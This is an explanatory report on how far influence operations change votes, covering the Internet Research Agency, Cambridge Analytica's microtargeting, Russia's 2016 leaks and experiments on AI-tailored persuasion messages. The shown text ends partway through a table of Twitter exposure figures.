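# Overstated and understated effects of influence operations, and what they teach about AI misuse

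## What is an influence operation, and what counts as overstating or understating its effect?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and commercial contractors all run them. The best-known example is Russia's effort around the 2016 United States presidential election, which included the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. People have argued ever since about what it achieved. An efficacy claim is any statement about how much an operation changed beliefs, votes or other behaviour.

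Two American presidents have made opposite claims about whether Russian interference affected the outcome of the 2016 election. In March 2018 Donald Trump acknowledged that "there was meddling" but told reporters that "the Russians had no impact on our votes whatsoever" (White House, *Remarks by President Trump and Prime Minister Löfven of Sweden*). In June 2019 Jimmy Carter said that a full investigation would show that Trump had lost and that Russian interference had put him in office. He also described that interference as "not yet quantified" (NPR, *Jimmy Carter Says He Sees Trump As An Illegitimate President*, 2019).

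According to an AP report (Ortutay and Jalonick, 2017), Facebook was about to tell the Senate that the Internet Research Agency had posted more than 80,000 times and might have reached 126 million users. That figure measures reach, a platform's count of the people who could have seen a message. Facebook estimated that it had placed the posts directly in the feeds of about 29 million people, and it warned that many of the 126 million may never have seen one. The count also covered the period up to August 2017, nine months after the 2016 election.

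Neither president's claim follows from that figure. The 126 million includes people who scrolled past a post as well as anyone who read one and switched candidates, so the number is compatible with no effect at all. Facebook's other statistic, that the agency's output made up less than one in 23,000 posts on the site, doesn't prove Trump's claim either, because it describes Facebook as a whole, and some voters' feeds will have contained far more of the material than others.

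### What the term covers

Definitions of influence operations differ mostly over secrecy. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, requires that an operation rely "in part or in whole on covert activity". A network of Philippine news organisations defines influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". MindaNews applies this definition to both domestic and foreign operators, and thinks most of them do it for money. *What you need to know about influence operations* (2023) explains that, under the Philippine approach, only some operations hide their origin, and an operation can include harassment, hacking and attacks that knock websites offline. The "usually" in the definition above leaves room for these cases.

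An influence operation differs from open campaigning mainly in concealing who is behind it. Voters who read a candidate's own leaflet know who wants their support and can discount its claims accordingly. Both operations and open campaigns can use advertising. The Internet Research Agency bought more than 3,000 Facebook advertisements, which were part of an operation because the buyer used a false identity.

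Falsehood is a poorer guide to whether something is an influence operation. In *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (Hendrix, 2024), Thomas Rid, a historian of covert propaganda at Johns Hopkins University, complained that "disinformation" has become a nearly useless word because people take it to mean lying. Many operations tell few lies, and people often lie without any organisation behind them. Olga Belogolova, who formerly led policy on influence operations at Meta, said in the same conversation that most of what foreign operators do is amplify existing quarrels. Rid gave a starker example from the Cold War, when West German journalists received documents on American nuclear targeting that were very probably genuine and almost certainly came from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. People also mistake ordinary arguments for influence operations. When Belogolova was an analyst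 at Facebook, policymakers kept sending in hashtags that they thought were Russian campaigns, but most turned out to be Americans arguing with one another.

### From activity to votes

A post has to clear several hurdles before it can change an election. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve, from exposure and attention through comprehension and memory to action, with each depending on success at all the earlier ones, as The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises the model. Since each step has only some probability of following from the last, the chance that a message finally changes behaviour is the product of those probabilities, a point that the marketing text *Advertising* draws from later work by McGuire and Staelin. For elections a shorter chain will do: content produced, reach, exposure, acceptance, persistence until voting day, votes. Content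 matters through the reach it obtains, and the rest is multiplication:

votes changed = reach × exposure rate × acceptance rate × persistence rate × voting rate

Exposure means that a person received the message. Acceptance has to be a net figure. It is the share of exposed people who moved towards the message because of it, minus the share who moved away because of it. The voting rate is the share of lasting changes of mind that end in a different vote. It is below one because some people cannot vote, some stay at home, and some choose their candidate on other grounds. The numbers below are invented.

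| Stage | Rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | – | 4,000,000 |
| Exposure | 25% | 1,000,000 |
| Acceptance | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Persistence | 40% | 2,000 |
| Votes | 20% | 400 |

A reach of four million yields 400 votes, but doubling each of the four rates raises the result to 6,400, and halving each lowers it to 25. An analyst who knows only the reach could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the votes.

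A message's effect also depends on who receives it and whether they pass it on. Some Facebook users received the Internet Research Agency's posts because they had already liked one of its pages, so their views probably had less room to shift than the average voter's. *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) cites sociological research from the 1940s and 1950s which found that media influence travels largely through opinion leaders and close groups. A message that few people saw can therefore matter if a trusted acquaintance repeats it, and wide exposure does not guarantee influence. An estimate has to repeat the chain for the people who hear the message secondhand, using a different acceptance rate.

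### How researchers measure an effect

The persuasive effect of a message is the average change it causes in people's attitudes or votes, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same voters both with and without the message, so researchers randomly assign people to receive it or not, then compare the two groups.

In a survey experiment, recruited participants receive the message inside a questionnaire. This mainly measures acceptance, because the experiment itself supplies the exposure. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, where many will ignore the message. One field experiment tested voting messages on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite it for showing that such messages affected actual voting, and that the effect depended on users' friends.

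*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 5,198 participants. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, and others watched an unrelated video. Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40 to 42 percent is two points, although it means 5 percent more supporters.

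Chen and colleagues also averaged answers to three questions, each on a five-point scale, and the video moved the average by 0.349 points. That is hard to compare with a result from a ten-point scale, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. If the standard deviation here were 1.2 points (an invented value), the effect would be about 0.29 standard deviations.

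Every estimate also has sampling error, which a 95 percent confidence interval expresses as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true effect. For the video, the interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.41 scale points immediately and from 0.12 to 0.27 after five weeks. An interval that includes zero is a null result, meaning that researchers cannot distinguish it from no effect. The upper end of the interval shows how large an effect remains possible, and it depends heavily on the size of the study.

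The same effect can also sound much larger when it is reported as a share of a smaller group. Economists often report a persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, define as the percentage who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. If 60 percent of an audience agreed beforehand, a one-point shift in the whole audience is a persuasion rate of 2.5 percent, because only 40 percent were left to persuade.

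Estimating votes from any of these survey measures requires a further guess. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14 percent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Using the lowest answer, they cut the five-week effect to 0.05 percentage points and multiplied it by the 42 million viewers that YouTube said a month's campaign would reach, which gives 21,000 votes. The median answer would have given 294,000 votes, and the highest 1.26 million. Even the lowest total may be too high, because it counts each new supporter of lower college fees as a new vote for a candidate.

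### Inflation and deflation

The term "threat inflation" comes from the study of foreign policy. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) studied the case for invading Iraq and gave four tests, any one of which is enough to show threat inflation: claims outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible, a series of worst-case claims about unrelated questions, double standards in judging intelligence, and circular reasoning.

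For influence operations, it is more useful to define threat inflation slightly differently, as stating a larger effect, or more certainty of a large effect, than the evidence supports. Threat deflation means stating a smaller effect, or more certainty of no effect, than the evidence supports. Neither definition depends on motive, so an honest mistake counts. Kaufmann's tests also apply to deflation with little change. For example, someone who concludes that an operation failed because it was crude, and calls it crude because it failed, is reasoning in a circle, as the Iraq hawks did.

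Under both definitions, a claim is judged against the evidence available when it is made, regardless of what later proves true or which conclusion is more welcome. Saying "the effect was tiny" is not deflation if good studies show a tiny effect, and saying "nobody has measured it" is neither error. Most claims probably go wrong by being too certain. When a dozen specialists differ by a factor of sixty on how one advertisement's effect would carry over to the real world, most estimates of its size are plausible, but the evidence doesn't support stating any of them with confidence. Carter's claim was inflated because it gave a definite verdict on something he himself called "not yet quantified". Trump's "whatsoever" was deflated because a claim of exactly zero effect needs measurement as much as a claim of a decisive effect does.

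### Existence, illegality, size and success

Many bad claims about whether an influence operation worked begin as sound claims that it existed, was illegal or was large. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and none of them shows that the operation worked.

Investigators use account records, payments and website registrations to establish that an operation exists. *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) points out that even where such evidence exposes a campaign, its effects remain hard to measure. Courts and regulators decide whether an operation was illegal by comparing conduct with a statute. A regulator can find that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that worked with data from Facebook profiles, broke the law without finding that it changed any votes. Rid told Hendrix that many people read the American indictment of the Internet Research Agency as saying that the agency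 had successfully shaped the election. The prosecutors had charged crimes that they could prove without showing that the agency changed the result.

Size is the easiest of the four to confuse with success, because platforms count it automatically. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* gives outside investigators a way to compare operations when they cannot tell what the operators wanted. It sorts operations into six categories by how far their material spreads between communities, across platforms and into news and policy debate. As Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains, the scale does not measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. It is a reasonable way to decide which operation to investigate first, but a high category is not evidence of persuasion, nor is a low one evidence of failure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence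 Operations* argues that the scale suits operations seeking virality but fits badly where operators use fake personas to build relationships inside a community, as in a commercial service that the AI company Anthropic exposed in April 2025.

### Harms other than changed votes

An influence operation can do damage without winning anyone over. It can also change an election result without changing anyone's preferences, if it persuades one side's supporters to stay home. A study that measures only which candidate people prefer will miss this effect.

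Influence operations can also reach people through news coverage. Before the 2016 election, hackers stole and leaked emails from Democratic organisations and officials. Belogolova cites a Stanford study which found that the social media part of that operation got little attention until journalists covered the material. In France in 2017, a media blackout held back coverage of files that hackers had leaked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, and the stories that followed were mostly about who had done the hacking. Counting views of the operators' own posts would miss most of the difference between the two cases.

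Influence operations can also target individuals, and harassment harms its victims even if it changes no votes. Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?* (2024) found little sign that AI-enabled foreign campaigns had so far affected that year's elections, but described deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) of particular people as "very reputationally damaging".

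Distrust is the hardest of these harms to attribute to an operation. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency put up a website, easily traced to the agency, that told Americans in capital letters they were powerless to stop it. Belogolova reads this as an attempt to make people doubt elections in general, and notes that by 2020 a number of Americans did. But by then American politicians were also attacking the vote count. Saying that the operation caused the distrust is another efficacy claim, and it needs the same comparison with what would have happened without the operation.

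## Did Cambridge Analytica's personality targeting move votes?

Nobody has measured whether Cambridge Analytica changed any votes. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting the firm as able to sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). Regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada later worked out how the firm got and used its data, but none tested the effect on voters. Experiments by other researchers are a better guide to what the method could have achieved, and they suggest that any gain from knowing voters' personalities was small.

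Cambridge Analytica sold a form of microtargeting, which means using data about small groups or individuals to choose messages for them. Campaigns had long targeted voters by age, party and place, and the firm's selling point was that it could target them by personality.

### From a quiz to an advertisement

The idea came from psychologists at the University of Cambridge. As *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* recounts, David Stillwell developed a Facebook app called My Personality in 2007, and Michal Kosinski, then a doctoral student, joined the project. Researchers at the university's Psychometrics Centre built an algorithm that estimated five traits from the public Facebook pages a person had liked: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Opinion of the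 Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruling against Cambridge Analytica, Phillips gives the example that liking pages for George W. Bush, for rap and hip-hop and for the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality.

Cambridge Analytica learned of this research in late 2013 or early 2014 and wanted to sell it to American campaigns. It partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the same university who already had an app on Facebook. In April 2014 Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect that data.

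In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, to score people in eleven states. The survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves that summer, paying each a few dollars to answer questions and let the app download their Facebook data. Half the participants at first refused the download. The organisers then promised that the app would not take names or other identifying information, although it did take each user's Facebook ID. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans authorised the app, which also collected the names, birthdates, locations and likes of 50 to 65 million of their friends.

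Kogan trained his algorithm to match survey respondents' likes to their answers, so it could then score their friends from likes alone. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score, which is a low bar. In the field's most famous result, a computer needed about 300 likes to judge someone's personality better than their spouse could, according to Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

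A campaign could use a score only after someone matched it to a voter. SCL supplied American voter records, and the partners matched them to Facebook profiles by name, date of birth and location. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that SCL ended up with matched records on about 30 million voters. It also found that SCL's analysts used these records to predict partisanship and other characteristics, then sorted similar people into groups that a campaign could advertise to.

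AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor, handled much of the ad delivery. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019) describes Ripon, the software AggregateIQ built for SCL, which could list all the voters with a chosen set of characteristics. AggregateIQ uploaded names and email addresses from such lists to Facebook. Facebook matched them to accounts, showed those people the ads and, if the client wished, found other users who resembled them.

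### The brochure and the servers

SCL's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The ICO could compare this with what the firm actually held, because it had seized or obtained 42 computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. It set out its findings in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020, with an annex on the firm's methods. The annex has a partial inventory from September 2015, which includes these datasets:

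| Dataset | People | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| National voter files | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality inventories | 30 million | 10 |

Someone who appeared in all five would have had about 4,130 data points. Multiplying out each row and adding the results gives roughly 405 billion points, or about 1,760 for each of the 230 million adults mentioned in the brochure. The firm also held other material, including emails and survey answers, and the ICO never had a complete list. The ICO said only that the claim might be exaggerated.

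Personality inventories account for 0.3 billion of those 405 billion points, less than a tenth of one percent. This count is a crude measure of the data's value, since one fact about a voter's party can be more useful than hundreds about their shopping. But most of what the firm knew about voters came from commercial suppliers that other campaigns could also use. AggregateIQ told the Canadian investigators that American parties typically held this kind of information.

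Critics sometimes attributed more to Cambridge Analytica than its own brochure claimed. Drawing on a *Guardian* interview with Christopher Wylie, a whistleblower and former employee, *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics* states that the firm created psychological profiles of 230 million Americans, but the ICO's inventory lists personality data on 30 million.

The software was ordinary as well. SCL's analysts downloaded free data science libraries, tried different combinations of standard models and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. That weakens the firm's claim to a special technique, though standard tools can predict well.

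The models had some success predicting the characteristics of people in their training data, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. A model can fit quirks of its training data that don't recur in new people, and nearly all of the 30 million were new people. This was an informed judgement, as the ICO gave no accuracy figure. In internal messages, some of SCL's own staff also doubted the reliability of the processing and worried about the gap between the work and their leaders' public statements.

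### How the letter became an exoneration

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had played no part in the 2016 referendum campaign on British membership of the European Union beyond early enquiries involving membership data from the UK Independence Party. Facebook estimated that Kogan's app had collected data on at least a million British users, but the data he passed to SCL concerned registered voters in the United States. The ICO concluded that nobody could have used that data in the referendum.

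Its findings about America were much less definite. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, and found signs that SCL had applied similar personality models to Republican National Committee data. It could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews.

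Some press coverage treated the letter as exonerating the firm, which is hard to reconcile with the penalties. SCL Elections paid an £18,000 fine for ignoring an enforcement notice, Nix received a seven-year ban from acting as a company director, and the ICO wrote that the firm's poor data practices would probably have led to further action if it had kept trading. More importantly for this question, the ICO investigated how SCL processed personal data, whether others could repeat the method and what risks that would pose. It did not compare voters who saw the advertisements with voters who didn't. Citing the letter as proof that the targeting failed is therefore threat deflation, even if the firm's engineers were sceptical.

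The opposite mistake has lasted just as long, appearing in two papers published more than three years after the ICO's letter. Simchon and colleagues list Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union, as a Cambridge Analytica client, and Carrella and colleagues repeat the report that the firm targeted referendum voters with data from 50 million Facebook users. The confusion probably comes partly from AggregateIQ, which did work for Vote Leave. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the company advertised to people who had signed up on Vote Leave's websites and to Facebook users who resembled them. The ICO found no sign that AggregateIQ shared personal data between the referendum campaigns it served.

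The American and Canadian findings also concern conduct rather than whether the targeting persuaded voters. The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people who used the app, and ordered it to delete the data. The firm had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the commission accepted the alleged facts as undisputed. One of them was that Nix and his colleagues told Kogan their clients had given very positive feedback. This feedback is weak evidence of changed votes, since campaigns can't easily tell which votes an advertisement changed.

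SCL could have learned little from AggregateIQ's reports about whether the advertisements moved votes. For each advertisement, Facebook told AggregateIQ how many times it had appeared, how many clicks it had received and what share of the uploaded list Facebook had matched to accounts. Facebook did not identify who had clicked, and the figures did not show how anyone voted. The Canadian regulators faulted AggregateIQ for failing to check that voters had consented to such use of their data, and for weak security that put the information of more than 35 million people at risk.

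On 19 March 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal in a separate case against Facebook, and it has yet to rule. According to CIPPIC (2026), a technology law clinic, only 272 Canadians installed Kogan's app, but Facebook estimated that it might have disclosed data on more than 600,000. The ruling will be about consent and data protection.

### What personality matching would need to work

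Suppose there are two personality types and a campaign has written one advertisement for each. Let *m* be the persuasive effect on people who get the advertisement meant for them, *n* the effect on people who get the other one, and *p* the share of people whose type the campaign predicts correctly. Compared with handing out the two advertisements at random,

gain from targeting = (*p* − ½) × (*m* − *n*)

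So the campaign needs to predict personality well, and people of different types have to respond differently. If *m* is 3 percentage points and *n* is 1, both invented figures, perfect prediction gains one point, 60 percent accuracy gains 0.2 points, and 50 percent accuracy gains nothing. The ICO's doubts about accuracy therefore matter, though they don't settle the question.

A real campaign has a further option, which is to send everyone its best general advertisement. If that has effect *g*, targeting pays only when

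*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *n* > *g*

With the same figures and *g* = 2.5, the campaign would have to classify 75 percent of people correctly to break even. Much of the disagreement among researchers arises because some studies compare targeted messages with badly matched ones, while others compare them with good general ones.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Matz and colleagues (2017), whose co-authors included Kosinski and Stillwell. They ran Facebook advertisements tailored to people's predicted extraversion or openness. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the study involved more than 3.5 million people, and that matching advertisements to personality changed what people bought. Unlike survey experiments, the study measured real purchases in ordinary surroundings.

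Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's delivery was not random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects which members of it see each advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Matched and mismatched advertisements may therefore have reached different sorts of people, some already more likely to buy. Having millions of participants doesn't remove this imbalance. Matching may still have worked, but the purchases can't be confidently credited to it. The same problem would affect conclusions drawn from the click counts that AggregateIQ sent to SCL. Even a properly randomised study of shopping would be weak evidence about whether advertisements can change party loyalties that people have held for years.

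### Targeting by party, age and values

Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested political advertisements with random assignment. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people in an online survey video advertisements about a bill on American citizenship or a universal basic income. They used the answers to train a model to predict which video would work best on which kind of person. They then gave more than 5,000 new participants basic information about the policy, a random video, the video that had done best overall, or the video the model picked for them.

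Choosing each person's video by a single attribute, such as party, was as much as 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best overall video. Using more attributes, up to four, did not increase the advantage. The advantage differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment with a less common type of campaign.

The importance of the 70 percent gain depends on how many votes the best general video would have won. If that number was 1,000, the targeted version would have won 1,700, but if it was ten, the targeted version would have won only 17. The whole gain also came from one attribute, which is a bigger problem for Cambridge Analytica's pitch, because a campaign that already knew voters' party and age would have had less reason to pay for a personality score. The study found no support for the idea that more data means more persuasion, but it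 did not test personality scores predicted from likes, so it can't rule out that they have some value.

Rand also pointed out that commercial advertisers have an advantage over political ones. A company selling goods on Facebook learns who bought them and can use that to keep improving its targeting, but campaigns seldom get reliable information about how individuals voted.

Simchon and colleagues cite research in which targeted Facebook advertisements raised turnout in close contests on prominent issues, and other research in which targeting helped stop a party's supporters from defecting. Carrella and colleagues mention an allegation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign showed Black voters Hillary Clinton's past remarks to discourage them from voting. Campaigns can target people for turnout without personality data, though, because voter files already record who votes regularly.

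### Messages that AI writes for one reader

Tappin's team had to make every video in advance. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can write a new message for each person in seconds. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested such messages from OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. Most participants read an argument of about 200 words tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. Others read a general argument or one tailored to incorrect facts. A control group read nothing. The table gives the rise in support over the control group, in percentage points.

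| Issue | Correct facts | General argument | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored arguments did no better than general ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 one more fact about the reader raised the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the inequality above, *m* was smaller than *g*, so even perfect knowledge of the reader would not have made targeting worthwhile.

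This null result is fairly informative. The difference between tailored and general arguments was −1.4 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8. Even at the top of that range, the advantage from tailoring would be about a seventh of the general argument's effect, far below the 70 percent that Tappin and colleagues found.

Both studies can be right. Tappin's model was trained on thousands of people's reactions to predict which video would work on whom, while GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to, say, a religious Republican in his fifties without such data. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been poor, or that it may have reduced groups to stereotypes that put their members off. They also suggest that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. Their result applies to GPT-4 as it was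 in July 2023, with one style of instruction, and they expected later models to do better. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the study as proof that AI could not improve personalised persuasion, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024).

Simchon and colleagues came closer to Cambridge Analytica's method because they targeted a personality trait, openness to experience. In their first two studies, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. In two more, with about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements to suit readers high or low in openness. For each standard deviation between an advertisement's openness score and the reader's own, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale for the original advertisements and by 0.03 for ChatGPT's. The drop of 0.01 for GPT-3's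 was not statistically significant.

These effects are tiny, and they come from comparing better matches with worse ones. None of the four studies included a strong general advertisement. If a mismatched message puts people off, such a study will show a benefit from matching even where a campaign would do just as well sending everyone the same message. In the NATO result in the table, the correctly tailored argument did much better than the wrongly tailored one but worse than the general one.

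Simchon and colleagues nevertheless calculated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, and noted that elections are often decided by fractions of a percent. But their simulation counted someone as persuaded when a rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of the scale, and people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote. The paper cites a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which is real but too weak to convert ratings into votes. Using the 2,490 figure as a guide to elections therefore exaggerates the threat.

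Carrella and colleagues ran three follow-up studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. Participants again rated targeted advertisements as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning that the text seemed tailored to them made no meaningful difference. The researchers recruited only people who scored in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness on a questionnaire. That suited a test of warnings, but it probably makes targeting look stronger than it would be among ordinary voters, whose traits a campaign has to guess.

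The largest number in this debate comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Carrella and colleagues report that the odds of a change of opinion were 81.7 percent higher against a GPT-4 that had personal information than against a human. If half of the people facing a human changed their minds, about 65 percent of those facing this GPT-4 would. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives nearly the same number, 81.2 percent, as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and calls personalisation's role decisive. But the comparison was with human debaters, and GPT-4 beat them by a smaller margin even without the data, so the number combines that lead with the benefit of personal data.

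Later experiments have mostly failed to find a large benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers went beyond the single instruction that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4. They told models what each participant already thought and why, and in some studies trained models on conversations that included such details. Such information is far more relevant to persuasion than a trait guessed from ten likes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a review of the field, still finds the evidence split: messages tailored to personality or values can beat generic ones, but large studies find that microtargeting adds little once the generic message is strong.

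## Did Russia's 2016 operation change how Americans voted?

Researchers know much more about the effects of Russia's social media campaign than about those of its email leaks. The Internet Research Agency posted on social media and bought advertisements, and studies of Twitter users have found no sign that this changed opinions or votes. Russian military intelligence stole Democratic emails and arranged for others to publish them. These leaks are more likely to have mattered, because they changed what journalists wrote about and what debate moderators asked, but nobody has measured their effect on voters.

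### The trolls and the hackers

The Internet Research Agency's staff, often called trolls, wrote their posts in St Petersburg, in shifts that suited American time zones. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) reports that more than eighty of them were working on the American project in July 2016. The trolls often gathered an audience with harmless material before moving on to politics. *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (Jamieson, 2019) describes posts for Christians that at first asked users to "like" if they wanted Jesus to beat Hillary Clinton in a boxing match, and a later post that called her a murderer.

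According to Jamieson, the agency wanted evangelical Christians and veterans to turn out for Donald Trump. It tried to keep Black voters and Bernie Sanders supporters at home, and to move other left-leaning voters to Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. Shortly before election day, it told Black Facebook users, "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote."

Russia's intelligence services did the hacking. They entered the Democratic National Committee's network in July 2015 and stayed until at least June 2016, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017). The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, also broke into the personal email accounts of Democratic officials, including John Podesta, who ran Clinton's campaign. The GRU released material through the website DCLeaks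 and through "Guccifer 2.0", a supposed Romanian hacker, and passed more to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published the committee's emails in July 2016, just before the Democratic convention, and began publishing Podesta's on 7 October. American intelligence agencies saw no evident forgeries in what WikiLeaks published.

### What the official inquiries judged

In that January 2017 assessment, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly concluded with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Clinton. All three also judged that he hoped to improve Trump's chances, though the NSA had only moderate confidence in this. They did not assess the campaign's effect on the election result, explaining that they study foreign actors and do not analyse American public opinion.

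Russian intelligence also looked at a more direct way of changing a result, and gained access to parts of several state or local election boards. The Department of Homeland Security judged that the types of system involved played no part in counting votes.

James Clapper, who was director of national intelligence when the assessment came out, later told *The New Yorker* that "it stretches credulity to think the Russians didn't turn the election," as quoted in NextDraft's *Swingers*. He added that the official assessment had not tried to measure the effect on voters. His former position gives his opinion weight, but the agencies had collected no evidence on that question.

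Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, charged the Internet Research Agency and thirteen Russians in February 2018, then charged GRU officers in July. His final report in 2019 described both operations at length but did not estimate how many votes either had changed. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a passage that Almond and colleagues quote, found that the agency acted "at the direction of the Kremlin" and that its posts almost always favoured Trump. None of these inquiries studied voters, so their findings do not show whether Russia won the election for Trump.

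### How reach came to stand for influence

With no official estimate of the effect, people used the platforms' numbers. Jamieson writes in her article that 126 million Americans "were exposed" to the agency's posts, but that is the number of Facebook users who could have seen them. She also writes that a post about veterans engaged 737,178 users, but this number is the sum of likes, reactions and comments, so it double-counts anyone who both liked the post and commented on it.

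Twitter counted 288 million views of the agency's tweets in the ten weeks or so around the election, and 1.4 million direct interactions with them, such as likes and retweets. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, treat these figures as extreme upper and lower limits on the number of people who might have seen a tweet. Their own estimate is 32 million, which they reached by multiplying the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter by 63 percent, the share of American users in their study who had at least one of the agency's tweets in their feeds.

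Reports about the operation often treated wide distribution as success. A 2019 analysis of the agency's tweets, which downes.ca's *Twitterbots* summarises, called the campaign "incredibly successful at pushing out and amplifying its messages", a claim about distribution that the data may well support. A Politico story, quoted in Political Wire's *Russia's Manipulation of Twitter Far Bigger Than Believed* (2019), described the campaign as "more effective than previously known" because it had reached large numbers of real users. A report from Oxford charted the likes and shares that the agency's posts received and concluded that the Twitter campaign was "long and successful". Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), who quote that conclusion in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, point out that such judgements rest largely on reading the posts and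 counting engagement.

### What Twitter users saw in 2016

Eady and colleagues had data on both the feeds and the opinions of individual people, which the platforms' totals lack. The survey company YouGov questioned 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter accounts. It surveyed them three times between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed in the eight months before the election and identified those from accounts Twitter later tied to foreign governments.

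They found 786,634 such posts, 86 percent of them Russian, and a few people received most of the Russian ones. Applying the shares that Eady and colleagues report gives roughly these numbers:

| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Russian posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Other 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | 10 |

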